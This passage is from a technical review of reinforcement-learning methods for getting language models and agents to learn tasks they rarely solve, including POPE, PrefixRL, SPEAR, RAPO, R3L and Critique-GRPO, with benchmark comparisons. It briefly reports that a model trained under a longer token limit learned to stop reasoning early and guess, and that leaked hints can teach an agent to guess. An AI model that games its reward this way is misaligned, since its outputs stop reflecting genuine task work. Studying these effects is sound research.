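The gains were smaller on real mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 45.9% of the held-out problems when trained with progressive point matching, compared with 44.1% when trained with GRPO. Progressive point matching did slightly worse than GRPO on AIME 2025. But on a set of problems that the model had failed 16 times in a row, it beat every other method tested, including Qu and colleagues' guided training, which the next section covers.

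On those problems, training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked better than training with 8,000, even though the test allowed 16,000. At 4,000 tokens the model could never finish, so all its reward came from intermediate results. At 8,000 it could sometimes reach the answer, and it learned to stop reasoning early and guess. The theorem about the best policies doesn't apply here, because it assumes the model can always finish within the limit.

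Progressive point matching also needs a reference solution for every task and a reliable way to recognise each intermediate result. A program can do this for simple puzzles, but Fu and colleagues used a Gemini model as the judge for the mathematics problems. An AppWorld run with 2,880 rollouts per update would need 11,520 judgments per update if each rollout were split into four segments. An attempt that takes a completely different route may earn nothing until it reaches the answer, so on the hardest tasks the method favours approaches similar to the reference solution.

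## Building on known successes

A known solution can be used to train the model as well as to score its attempts. If a person, another model, an earlier run or a long search has solved a task once, the model in training can imitate that solution or continue from partway through it. These methods can make a task learnable even if ordinary sampling would almost never solve it, but they all need at least one success to start from.

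### Imitation before reinforcement learning

The most direct approach is to fine-tune the model on known solutions before starting reinforcement learning. If this raises the success rate on a task from 0.01% to 5%, a group of 32 attempts will be informative 81% of the time instead of 0.3%. This can work well when the model is weak and the solutions come from a similar system, as in Pan and colleagues' software-repair experiments.

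Qu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reference solutions before reinforcement learning worked badly on 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. Every problem had a reference solution, mostly written by people. After several passes over these solutions, the model had memorised them, and its entropy was too low for reinforcement learning to find anything new. When training stopped earlier, the model had only partly fitted the solutions. Its entropy was high, and it could not write reliably in either its own style or theirs.

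| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Imitating the start of a solution, then the model's own successful ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the two imitation scores include later reinforcement learning. In a separate test, the last model in the table was trained with reinforcement learning. Its entropy collapsed, and it still solved fewer hard problems than POPE, the group's own method.

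Human solutions leave out the false starts and checks that a reasoning model relies on, so copying them may disrupt how the model reasons. But style can't be the only problem, because training on a model's own solutions can cause trouble too. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on one of its own correct solutions to each of 1,000 hard problems. During the reinforcement learning that followed, entropy fell as low as 0.01, and pass@64 began to drop after about 100 steps. They expect a much larger set of solutions would prevent this, but collecting it would take more compute.

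### Why foreign solutions destabilise the update

Another option is to put a known solution into the group as if the model had written it. LUFFY, a 2025 method from Yan and colleagues, can combine one outside solution with seven of the model's own attempts. If all seven fail, the group still has one success, which gets a large advantage.

The largest updates then come from text that the model would hardly ever write. A small increase in a token's score raises its log-probability by about 1 − p times that increase, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.1%. On-policy training seldom makes updates this large because the model rarely samples such unlikely tokens, but an outside solution may contain hundreds of these tokens.

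In theory, importance weighting corrects for the difference in source. It multiplies the update by the ratio of the solution's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio is a product over all the solution's tokens. If the current model gives each of 10,000 tokens 1% less probability than the source did, the weight is about 10⁻⁴⁴, and if it gives each 1% more, the weight is about 10⁴³. A solution written by a person has no source probability, so its weight can't be computed.

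Practical systems weight each token separately and cap the weights. This keeps the weights manageable, but the update no longer follows the true policy gradient. When Setlur and colleagues tried it with successes sampled from the original model, some weights were as small as 0.001. The gradient later spiked and the training reward collapsed.

Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably with human solutions. In *RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), LUFFY trained stably enough to be scored but did worse than GRPO. Across ten mathematics and search benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.7% with GRPO, 44.8% with LUFFY and 38.9% with imitation alone. Both groups were testing LUFFY as a competitor to their own methods, so its developers might have got better results.

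### POPE step by step

Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) uses a solution only to give the model a better starting point:

1. Take one known solution to each hard problem, from a person or a stronger model. Some of the solutions came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and let the untrained model continue from each one.
3. Keep the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, choose a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
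4. Add this prefix to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
5. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts.

The update applies only to what the model writes, so the model isn't trained to imitate the prefix directly, and training stays on-policy. A short prefix is better because a long one could leave the model with only the last few lines to work out. The prefix stays the same throughout training.

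The next table shows scores without and with guidance, in percent. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is usually harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 → 15.5 | 32.9 → 42.5 | 49.6 → 53.1 | 31.0 → 37.8 |
| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2 → 14.3 | 23.8 → 38.9 | 57.2 → 58.8 | 37.2 → 38.1 |
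| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 → 14.0 | 25.1 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 62.0 | 37.0 → 40.5 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance raised pass@16 by almost 10 points but pass@1 by only 2, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve occasionally. The effect on pass@1 was much larger in the mixtures, where easy problems had slowed progress on the hard ones through ray interference. Extra practice on the unguided hard problems can't explain this, because adding guided prompts to the largest mixture reduced those problems from 20% of the training set to 17%.

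The hard-set scores are measured on the training problems, so a model that had only memorized the answers would also do well. The HMMT results are better evidence of a general improvement, especially the rise in pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4% in the largest mixture. On AIME 2025, guidance made almost no difference once the training set included 1,000 easy problems. POPE is therefore most useful for problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve.

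### Why guided practice transfers

At test time the model gets no prefix, so guided training helps only if it carries over to the original problem. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to finish from a promising intermediate point, so an unguided attempt then only has to get close to such a point. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so guided attempts also pass through stages that resemble the start of an unguided one.

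To test this, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the prefix. The model then solved more of the guided problems but had a lower pass@32 on the unguided ones. In one example, an inequality problem, the model trained with the normal instruction reused several ideas from the prefix when it worked unguided, while the model trained with the modified instruction took a different route.

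This supports their explanation, but a simpler one would predict the same result. When the model restates part of the prefix in its own words, the restatement becomes part of its rollout, and training reinforces it if the rollout succeeds. POPE may teach the first steps of the known solution after all, in wording the model is already likely to produce.

### PrefixRL and the cost of the first success

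POPE needs someone who can already solve the problem, but PrefixRL, the method in Setlur and colleagues' paper, can get its solutions from the model itself. It samples attempts at each problem until one succeeds, then cuts that attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. It trains on the original problem and the three prefixed versions, again leaving the prefix out of the update. Amrith Setlur co-led both projects, so their results are not fully independent.

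The experiments used 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times each. The strongest baseline imitated the same successes that PrefixRL uses, then applied reinforcement learning. On the original problems without prefixes, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as this baseline with half the compute, and its final reward was more than three times as high. The final gap was over 45 percentage points, which implies that the baseline solved roughly 20% of the problems and PrefixRL roughly 65%. With Qwen3-4B, the gap was 30 points.

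The compute figures include the search for the first successes. The imitation baseline needs the same successes, so including the search doesn't affect which of the two methods uses less compute. It matters more in the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't require this search. But ordinary training improved only slowly, even when the group size rose from 8 to 64.

"Half the compute" refers to arithmetic operations, but generation takes far more time than its share of the arithmetic suggests. The initial search is all generation, so the saving in GPU-hours could be smaller. But PrefixRL also generated less than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary training, because prefixed attempts start partway through. Without timings, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

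These rewards also come from the training problems. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL beat the strongest imitation baseline by 12 points at equal compute. The paper also reports a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on this exam but doesn't specify what scored 38.2%, so the 12-point gain is the safer figure to use.

An example from the paper's theory shows why prefixes can help so much. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, and only one sequence earns a reward. Random attempts succeed about one time in a million. If the model starts from the first 19 correct steps, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last step. It can then start from 18 correct steps, and so on back to the beginning. The number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the task's length instead of doubling with every step. A language-model agent has many more choices per step, but the same principle applies.

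With PrefixRL, what the model learns spreads to earlier steps even though training doesn't shorten the prefixes in this way. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, performance improved first at similar prefix lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the original problems. With only very long prefixes, this took up to 800 training steps. The model can also depart from the solution it is given. On one problem, about 90% of its initial attempts used a theorem that appeared in many of the prefixes. Training made the theorem less common and favoured another approach that had appeared in less than 2% of attempts.

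The successes can come from a different model. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own, and took less compute to find. Llama's prefixes were less useful for Qwen. When a stronger model is available, using it for the search will probably take less compute.

Both methods were tested only on mathematics, where a prefix is just text. In AppWorld, the system would also have to rerun the code in the prefix on a fresh copy of the apps. Rerunning code would be harder with live websites or other systems that change over time.

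### Replaying an agent's own successes

GRPO normally trains on a rare success for one batch and then discards it, even though the next one may be many batches away. SPEAR, a method introduced in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025), stores trajectories with a positive advantage in a buffer and trains on them again over the next few steps.

Simple replay made entropy collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model fitted the few early successes too closely and stopped exploring. SPEAR therefore increases the weight of replay gradually and excludes some of the tokens that would reduce entropy most. It also rewards tool use with a bonus that shrinks during training.

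An old success is less informative once the model has improved. SPEAR therefore recalculates the advantage of each stored success as its reward minus the median of recent group averages. A success with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of 0.8 when the median is 0.2, but only 0.1 once the median has risen to 0.9. But the median is taken across all tasks, so when the model has mastered most of them, a stored success on a task it still fails loses nearly all its weight, just when it would be most useful. Calculating a separate baseline for each task would avoid this.

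The ablation separates replay from the tool bonus:

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| with replay | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| with replay and tool bonus | 88.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| with replay | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| with replay and tool bonus | 85.2% | 84.6% |

Replay accounts for most of the gain on WebShop, while the tool bonus accounts for most of the smaller model's gain on ALFWorld. The larger model's ALFWorld score of 90.6% may be a copying error, because the model's scores on all six task types are identical to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a different algorithm.

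The gains were smaller over a stronger baseline that combined several known improvements to GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SPEAR raised success from 92.4% to 93.8% on ALFWorld and from 80.5% to 84.8% on WebShop. Qin and colleagues estimate that replay adds 10 to 25% more computation in theory, but they found little difference in running time, since replay needs no new rollouts. However, the models succeeded occasionally from the start, and the buffer has nothing to replay for a task that has never produced a success.

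### Borrowing single steps from another agent

Retrieval-augmented policy optimization (RAPO) inserts individual steps from another agent into the model's rollouts. Before training, a 14-billion-parameter agent attempts every training question several times. The system keeps the attempts with the highest rewards, splits them into steps, and stores each step with the history before it.

In RAPO, some rollouts in each group are ordinary. In the others, the model writes each step after the first only half the time. Otherwise, the system retrieves the stored step whose history is most similar to the current one, and the model continues from there. The update excludes the retrieved text. RAPO also rewards retrievals that make an uncertain model more confident, but this reward only scales the ordinary advantage, so it has no effect when every rollout in a group fails.

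RAPO raised the average score on the ten mathematics and search benchmarks by 4.6 to 7.0 points over GRPO for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It beat the best competing agent method by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Each training step was about 1.2 times as fast as with GRPO because the model wrote less text itself. The timing doesn't seem to include how long the larger agent took to produce the stored steps.

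RAPO still beat GRPO when Zhang and colleagues replaced every retrieved step with a random one. They present this as evidence that the method is robust to poor retrieval. It also means some of the gain doesn't depend on retrieving relevant steps. The interruptions may make the rollouts more varied, or the other changes to the update may help.

A borrowed step includes the tool's reply as well as the action. Reusing the reply is fairly safe for a web search or a calculation, because the result is usually still true in the new rollout. In AppWorld, however, the reply might report a payment that never took place in the current copy of the apps, so the system would have to carry out the borrowed action again and use the new reply.

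### Letting a small network explore first

In some environments, a much smaller network can find the first success. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six symbolic tasks, including Sudoku, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. A language model uses billions of parameters to generate each token, even if a game has only four possible moves. A small network can choose a move directly and play far more games in the same time.

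The SCOUT method has three stages. First, small networks learn each game by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the best one records expert games. Second, a program converts these games into dialogues, with the space for reasoning left blank, and the language model learns to imitate them. Finally, the language model continues with reinforcement learning and can start to write its own reasoning.

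Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's Sudoku score rose from 0 to 0.29 after imitation and to 0.97 after reinforcement learning. Its average across all tasks reached 0.86, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older commercial model not trained on these games. Wang and colleagues also report using about 60% fewer GPU-hours.

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked here, although it failed on hard mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a small network can produce as many expert games as needed, so the language model doesn't have to learn from a single solution per task. The games also consist of short moves with no written reasoning, so imitation had less of the model's own style to disrupt.

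SCOUT depends on a fast simulator, a compact description of the current state and a small set of actions. AppWorld has a simulator, but its actions are pieces of Python code, which a small network can't realistically discover by trial and error. SCOUT is therefore better suited to games and simple control problems than to most software agents.

### Who pays for the success

The methods differ most in where the success comes from:

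| Method | Source of the success | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person, another model or earlier sampling | Collecting enough solutions |
| POPE | A person or a stronger model | One solution per problem and a search for the right prefix |
| PrefixRL | The model itself or another model | Sampling until each problem has one success |
| SPEAR | The current training run | 10 to 25% more computation |
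| RAPO | Another agent | Several attempts per task by that agent |
| SCOUT | A small network | A fast simulator and training the network |

Sampling the first success can take more rollouts than the training that follows. In the PrefixRL experiments, 512 failed rollouts on each of 1,000 problems add up to 512,000, not counting any further rollouts needed to find a success. The main training run had 400 steps with eight rollouts per prompt. If each batch contained 128 prompts, the run generated about 410,000 rollouts.

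This compute is easier to justify if later runs can reuse the solutions. A stored solution remains correct as the model changes, as long as the task stays the same, and the exchange between Llama and Qwen suggests that other models can use it too. SPEAR collects successes with less compute, but it keeps them for only a few steps. A developer who expects to train several models on the same tasks has a good reason to keep every verified success, especially on the hardest tasks.

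If no one has solved a task, a developer can search for a solution, but the number of tokens needed still depends on the success rate. At one success in 70,000 attempts, finding the first one in an environment like AppWorld would take about 770 million tokens on average. Even a known solution may not help if the model lacks the knowledge to continue from it. Qu and colleagues suspect that the model would then have to be trained on the solution itself, which brings back the risks of memorisation and instability. Without a solution to start from, developers often have only the model's own failed attempts to work with.

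## Repairing failed attempts

A failed rollout often starts well, and an agent's failure usually leaves evidence of what went wrong, such as an error message. Repair methods restart the model from partway through a failed rollout, give it advice about its mistake, or do both. They don't need a known solution, although some use the correct answer or a stronger model to produce the advice.

### Restarting from inside a failure

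In the earlier example of a 50-step task where each step works 90% of the time, a rollout from the start succeeds 0.5% of the time, so a group of eight includes a success only about 4% of the time. If a failed rollout went well for its first 40 steps, a continuation from there has ten steps left and succeeds 35% of the time, so a group of eight continuations is informative 97% of the time. But if the rollout had made an irreversible mistake at step 30, every continuation from step 40 would fail. A good restart point is therefore as late as possible before the irreversible mistake.

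Deep Dense Exploration, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, chooses restart points without looking for the mistake:

1. Sample eight rollouts from the start and score them.
2. Divide each failed rollout into segments. For an agent, each turn is a segment.
3. Pick one restart point at random, with probability proportional to r² · s(r). Here r is the point's position in the rollout, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and s(r) is the estimated chance that a restart there will produce at least one success.
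4. Sample eight continuations from that point.
5. Compare each continuation with the other seven to get its advantage, and update the model only on the new text. Add this to the ordinary GRPO update.

The factor r² favours late points, which sampling from the start rarely reaches. The method fits s(r) to the results of earlier restarts, and s(r) usually falls towards the end of a rollout. Guo and colleagues tested this decline on 636 failures by sampling eight continuations from each of about 6,300 points. Late points were less often recoverable, but position predicted recoverability only moderately well, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

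In the grade-school mathematics experiments described earlier, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.7% with this method. GRPO levelled off at about 66% as groups grew, scoring 66.0% with groups of 32. This method also uses 32 rollouts for a task with three failures, but 24 of them are partial, because each failure adds eight continuations. The most direct test of restarting late kept the extra continuations but started nearly all of them close to the beginning, and scored 65.5%. Late restarts therefore added about 2 points, though the exact figure is uncertain because small changes to the exponent on r also moved the score by more than a point.

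For the same training time, eight continuations from one point worked better than four from each of two points. Training with restarts also avoided the loss of variety that often follows reinforcement learning. With 128 samples per problem, the untrained model solved 91.4% of problems, the GRPO model 88.4% and the model trained with restarts 92.9%.

The gains were larger for an agent that answers questions with a search tool. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 45.1% on one benchmark and from 36.3% to 43.9% on another. Tree-GRPO, which restarts from random points, reached 42.4% and 43.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restarting partway through an attempt rather than from choosing the restart point well.

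### Returning the environment to an earlier state

A search leaves the documents unchanged, so the search agent can restart from the text of its earlier turns, but many agents change their environment. If an AppWorld agent pays a roommate at turn 30 and the system restarts it from turn 20 without undoing the payment, the agent may pay again and fail the task because the first payment is still in place.

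To restart an attempt partway through, the system can rerun the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the environment, as with prefixes from known solutions, or save a snapshot of the environment after every turn. Snapshots avoid the rerun but take storage. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run would have needed about 121,000 snapshots per update (2,880 rollouts of about 42 turns each). Neither option can undo outside effects, such as an email sent from a live account, so restarts work best in simulators and containers.

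### R3L step by step

R3L, which Shi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, asks the model itself where a rollout went wrong. With a group size of 8, it works as follows:

1. Sample four ordinary rollouts.
2. Show the model each rollout with the environment's messages. The model writes a diagnosis that classifies the result, explains the cause of any problem, suggests a remedy and names the turn where the problem began.
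3. If the diagnosis is anything short of full success, return the environment to that turn and let the model continue with the diagnosis in its prompt.
4. Join the original beginning to the new ending, and delete the diagnosis.
5. Put the ordinary and repaired rollouts in one group and compute advantages. Leave the shared beginning out of the update, and give extra weight to the better rollouts.
6. Where a retry beat the original, also train the model by imitation on the diagnosis and the guided retry, so that it doesn't lose these skills.

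In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a keychain in a dresser. It circled the same furniture for 25 steps and never checked the second armchair, where the keychain was. The diagnosis attributed the failure to the lack of a systematic search and identified the first step as the turning point. The retry finished in eight steps and reused only the lesson from the failed rollout, so restarting from a late point would not have helped.

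Leaving out the shared beginning prevents a later mistake from counting against sound early steps. If two rollouts share their first 15 turns and only one succeeds, the difference in outcome must come from the later turns.

The extra weight is less clear because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, a rollout with the group's top reward gets an advantage of 3, and other positive advantages triple. Taken literally, this would reinforce every rollout in a group of eight failures, since all eight share the top reward of zero. In the appendix, a rollout with full reward gets an advantage of 1, and only the other positive advantages triple. The factor of three would then never apply on a pass-or-fail task.

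The second version fits the results better. Scores on ALFWorld, which is pass-or-fail, showed no clear trend as the factor rose from 1 to 7. The score on WebShop, which gives partial credit, fell from 0.663 at a factor of 3 to 0.614 at 7.

### How much R3L gains

The table shows average reward with GRPO and then with R3L:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.720 → 0.928 | 0.614 → 0.663 | 0.366 → 0.385 |
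| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.521 → 0.495 | 0.520 → 0.569 | 0.076 → 0.123 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.912 → 0.962 | 0.695 → 0.746 | 0.368 → 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.933 → 0.948 | 0.709 → 0.757 | 0.378 → 0.403 |

The large gain on ALFWorld with the smallest model is an exception. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference is two of the 140 test tasks. Even the large gain may be overstated, because another table in the paper lists 0.780 for GRPO with the same model, benchmark and group size.

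The paper also reports a 52% improvement on grade-school mathematics, from 0.474 with GRPO to 0.721 with R3L. The untrained model scored 0.665 in the same answer format. Training with GRPO on a different set of problems lowered that score, so most of the 52% comes from R3L avoiding this drop. When training and test problems came from the same source, GRPO reached 0.814 and R3L 0.867.

Removing one part of R3L at a time from the smallest model gives these scores:

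| Variant | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |
| Shared beginning included in the update | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.378 |
| No extra weight on better rollouts | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.373 |
| No diagnosis or retry | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.371 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |

On WebShop, diagnosis and retry account for most of the gain over GRPO. On ALFWorld, the model keeps most of its gain without repair. Shi and colleagues nevertheless credit repair and the masking of shared beginnings with about 60% of the ALFWorld gain, based on a separate run in which GRPO with only the extra weighting reached 0.807. The two ALFWorld runs without repair used similar methods but scored very differently, so repair could account for between about 16% and 58% of the gain.

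### How often a retry helps

Averaged over training, this share of retries scored higher than the original rollout:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65% | 24% | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 32% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 37% | 20% | 27% |

These rates don't isolate the value of the diagnosis, because on a task with a 50% success rate, a fresh attempt without advice would beat a failed one half the time. Retrying from the same turns without the diagnosis would have been a useful control.

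Shi and colleagues show that the diagnoses improve with training. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model named a turn within one step of the true mistake in 57% of cases after 100 training steps and 76% after 400. At step 400, retries succeeded 85% of the time when the named turn was right and 43% when it was wrong. They conclude that finding the right turn causes the retry to succeed. This is plausible, but simple mistakes are probably easier both to find and to fix, which could also explain the difference. Restarting the same failures from deliberately wrong turns would distinguish between the two explanations.

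With the total fixed at eight rollouts, the score on ALFWorld fell as the number of retries per ordinary rollout rose, from 0.928 with one retry to 0.913 with two in a row and 0.896 with four in a row. Longer chains of retries left fewer different failures to repair.

### What the repairs cost

On ALFWorld, R3L used 28 to 34% fewer turns than GRPO, because many retries start partway through an attempt and successful rollouts need no retry. Rollout time fell by only 6 to 8%, probably because writing diagnoses also takes time. The update took 10 to 18% longer because it included the imitation training. R3L therefore takes roughly as long per step as GRPO on these tasks, despite using fewer turns.

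Shi and colleagues criticise DAPO and RAFT for using too much compute on oversampling. They ran RAFT, whose scores appear in an earlier section, but they report no run with DAPO's dynamic sampling in the main results or the appendices. The "DAPO" column in their tables refers to a set of mathematics problems. Their experiments therefore can't show whether repairing failures takes less compute than replacing uninformative groups.

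### Critiques from another model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, took a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under GRPO. It failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They then gave it three kinds of feedback on those failures and let it try again:

| Feedback | Questions repaired |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 6.9% |
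| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The first row roughly controls for the effect of trying again, so the critique adds a great deal. Knowing the right answer didn't help, which suggests the model needed to know where its reasoning had failed.

Critique-GRPO turns this into a training method. If every attempt in a group fails, the model revises each one using a critique. The method adds some of the revisions to the group, giving priority to correct ones, and trains the model on the whole group without the critiques. It also reweights the tokens in the revisions. Ordinarily, a revision token's weight would be its probability p, so a token with a probability of 1% would count one-ninetieth as much as one with a probability of 90%. Replacing p with p/(p + 0.1) in the objective makes the two count almost equally, so the model learns faster from unfamiliar text.

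With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 47.1%, compared with 42.7% for the best version of GRPO. Of that 4.4-point lead, 2.8 points come from nine questions on a 40-question exam. Accuracy was also higher with Qwen3-8B (68.3% compared with 64.5%) and Qwen3-32B (77.6% compared with 73.7%), which makes a real gain more likely. In the ablation, adding revisions and selecting the better ones raised the average by 1.3 points, and the new token weights added 3.1. Besides finding repairs, the model therefore had to learn from text it would rarely write.

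GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the main experiments, so some of the gain could come from a stronger model's knowledge. But Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that a capable model can repair its own mistakes in mathematics.

The two papers report very different overheads. Shi and colleagues found that Critique-GRPO's rollouts took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long as GRPO's, but their version revised every attempt. Zhang and colleagues revise only when the whole group fails, and they report 2 to 6.5% more GPU-hours. That figure doesn't seem to include GPT-4o's computation, and it would rise on harder tasks, where more groups fail completely.

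With the smallest model on ALFWorld, Critique-GRPO scored 0.914 and R3L scored 0.928, again a difference of two tasks. Saving compute is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to restart from the mistake in this setting.

### Rewarding the diagnosis

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) train the model to diagnose its failures. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces only the tokens of the reflection, not the repaired answer. The aim is to teach a general skill instead of the solution to one task.

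After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 6.0% to 34.9% on the first attempt, and from 10.2% to 45.0% when it could reflect and try again. On single tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model rose from 66.4% to 72.2% on the first attempt, and from 69.4% to 77.3% with a second. That 77.3% is slightly higher than the score of a model ten times as large without this training.

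The first-attempt gains are surprising because training never directly reinforced a first attempt. Bensal and colleagues suggest that better reflection improves reasoning in general. Alternatively, some reflections may work out the answer or restate the required format, and reinforcing them would teach the task itself. Their main results compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show whether ordinary GRPO would have done as well with the same compute.

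The comparison in the R3L paper doesn't settle this either, because its baseline, Reflect-GRPO, is a different method that also trains on the repaired rollouts. Reflect-GRPO scored 0.878 on ALFWorld with the smallest model.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) extends the idea across tasks by having a model read a batch of rollouts and write new general instructions for the agent. The model's reward is the agent's average score when it repeats the same tasks under those instructions. Reusing the batch is convenient, but it can reward advice that works only on those tasks.

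### Hints after a failed group

A hint can rescue a failed group without addressing the particular mistake. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes HINT, which first samples an ordinary group. If every attempt fails, it samples again with an abstract hint about strategy, then computes the update as if the prompt had contained only the original question. It also shrinks updates that look unstable, for example because clipping removes much of them.

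Hints combined with an adjustment for unstable updates raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks over GRPO, from 39.9% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 29.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 10.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.1% with hints alone, so the adjustment added 0.8 percentage points.

The hints are deliberately vague. When Wang and colleagues gave the model parts of a solution instead, its training reward rose quickly but its test accuracy stayed flat. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algebra example. If the hint suggests factoring, the model still has to find the factors, but if the hint includes the factors, the critical step is already done. Either hint can turn a failed group into an informative one, but a success that depends on the second is unlikely to carry over to the original question, so the share of failed groups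 made informative is a poor measure of a hint's value.

Advice can be more specific in software tasks. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), an agent writes a patch and the environment runs the project's unit tests. If the patch fails, the agent receives guidance, which may include a plan or feedback from the environment. Training starts by imitating successful rollouts, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better rollout in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The system can collect these pairs in advance, so it doesn't need fresh rollouts for every update. Shi and colleagues left Agent-RLVR out of their comparison because they regard it as close to Reflect-GRPO with groups of two.

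### Learning to do without the advice

Most of these methods train a model to produce, without guidance, the responses it gives with guidance. This is a form of self-distillation, also called context distillation. For a task x and guidance g, the basic version samples a response y from π(· | x, g) and trains the model to raise log π(y | x).

Suppose a model makes the right API call 60% of the time with the guidance and 1% of the time without it. Plain distillation would train the unguided model to imitate the guided one, including the 40% of calls that the guided model gets wrong. R3L adds a reward, so it reinforces repairs that work and suppresses those that don't.

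The repaired text is off-policy, because the unguided model would seldom have written it. Importance weighting would multiply the call's weight in this example by 0.01/0.6, or about 1/60, which would remove most of the benefit. R3L does not use importance weighting, and Shi and colleagues report stable training without it.

Mixing guided and unguided rollouts also distorts the group's average. If one of four unguided rollouts succeeds and three of four guided ones do, the average is 0.5, and the unguided success gets an advantage of +1.00 instead of the +1.73 it would get among the unguided rollouts alone. Deep Dense Exploration avoids this distortion by comparing each continuation only with others that start from the same point.

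Advice can also contain information that the agent won't have later. For example, a diagnosis written after 25 steps in a simulated house could reveal which drawers are empty, and a retry from the first step could skip them. Once the system deletes the diagnosis from the rollout, the agent seems to have guessed correctly. Training on that rollout may teach the agent to guess instead of search. In mathematics, Shi and colleagues limit this risk by comparing the attempt with the correct answer but describing only the type of error.

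### Failures that repair can't fix

A weak model may not understand its own mistakes. In most of the R3L runs, retries were initially no better on average than the original rollouts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a longer warm-up than the 7-billion-parameter one, and its training reward rose later with R3L than with GRPO. Bensal and colleagues left out models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters because those models answered and reflected too poorly.

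Wrong critiques can be worse than no critiques. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, entropy exploded and performance fell. R3L is less vulnerable to bad diagnoses because a failed retry gets a negative advantage. But if all the ordinary rollouts and retries fail on a pass-or-fail task, the group still provides no learning signal.

The environment's messages must also contain some information about the mistake. An AppWorld agent that calls a function with the wrong arguments sees an error and can often work out the fix. An agent that pays three roommates and forgets the fourth sees three successful payments and no error. The final tests detect the omission, but a score of 0 alone gives the model little more information than the word "incorrect". A developer could show the model which test failed, provided the repaired rollout still finds the fourth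 roommate by looking up the contact list, as the agent would have to do on a new task.
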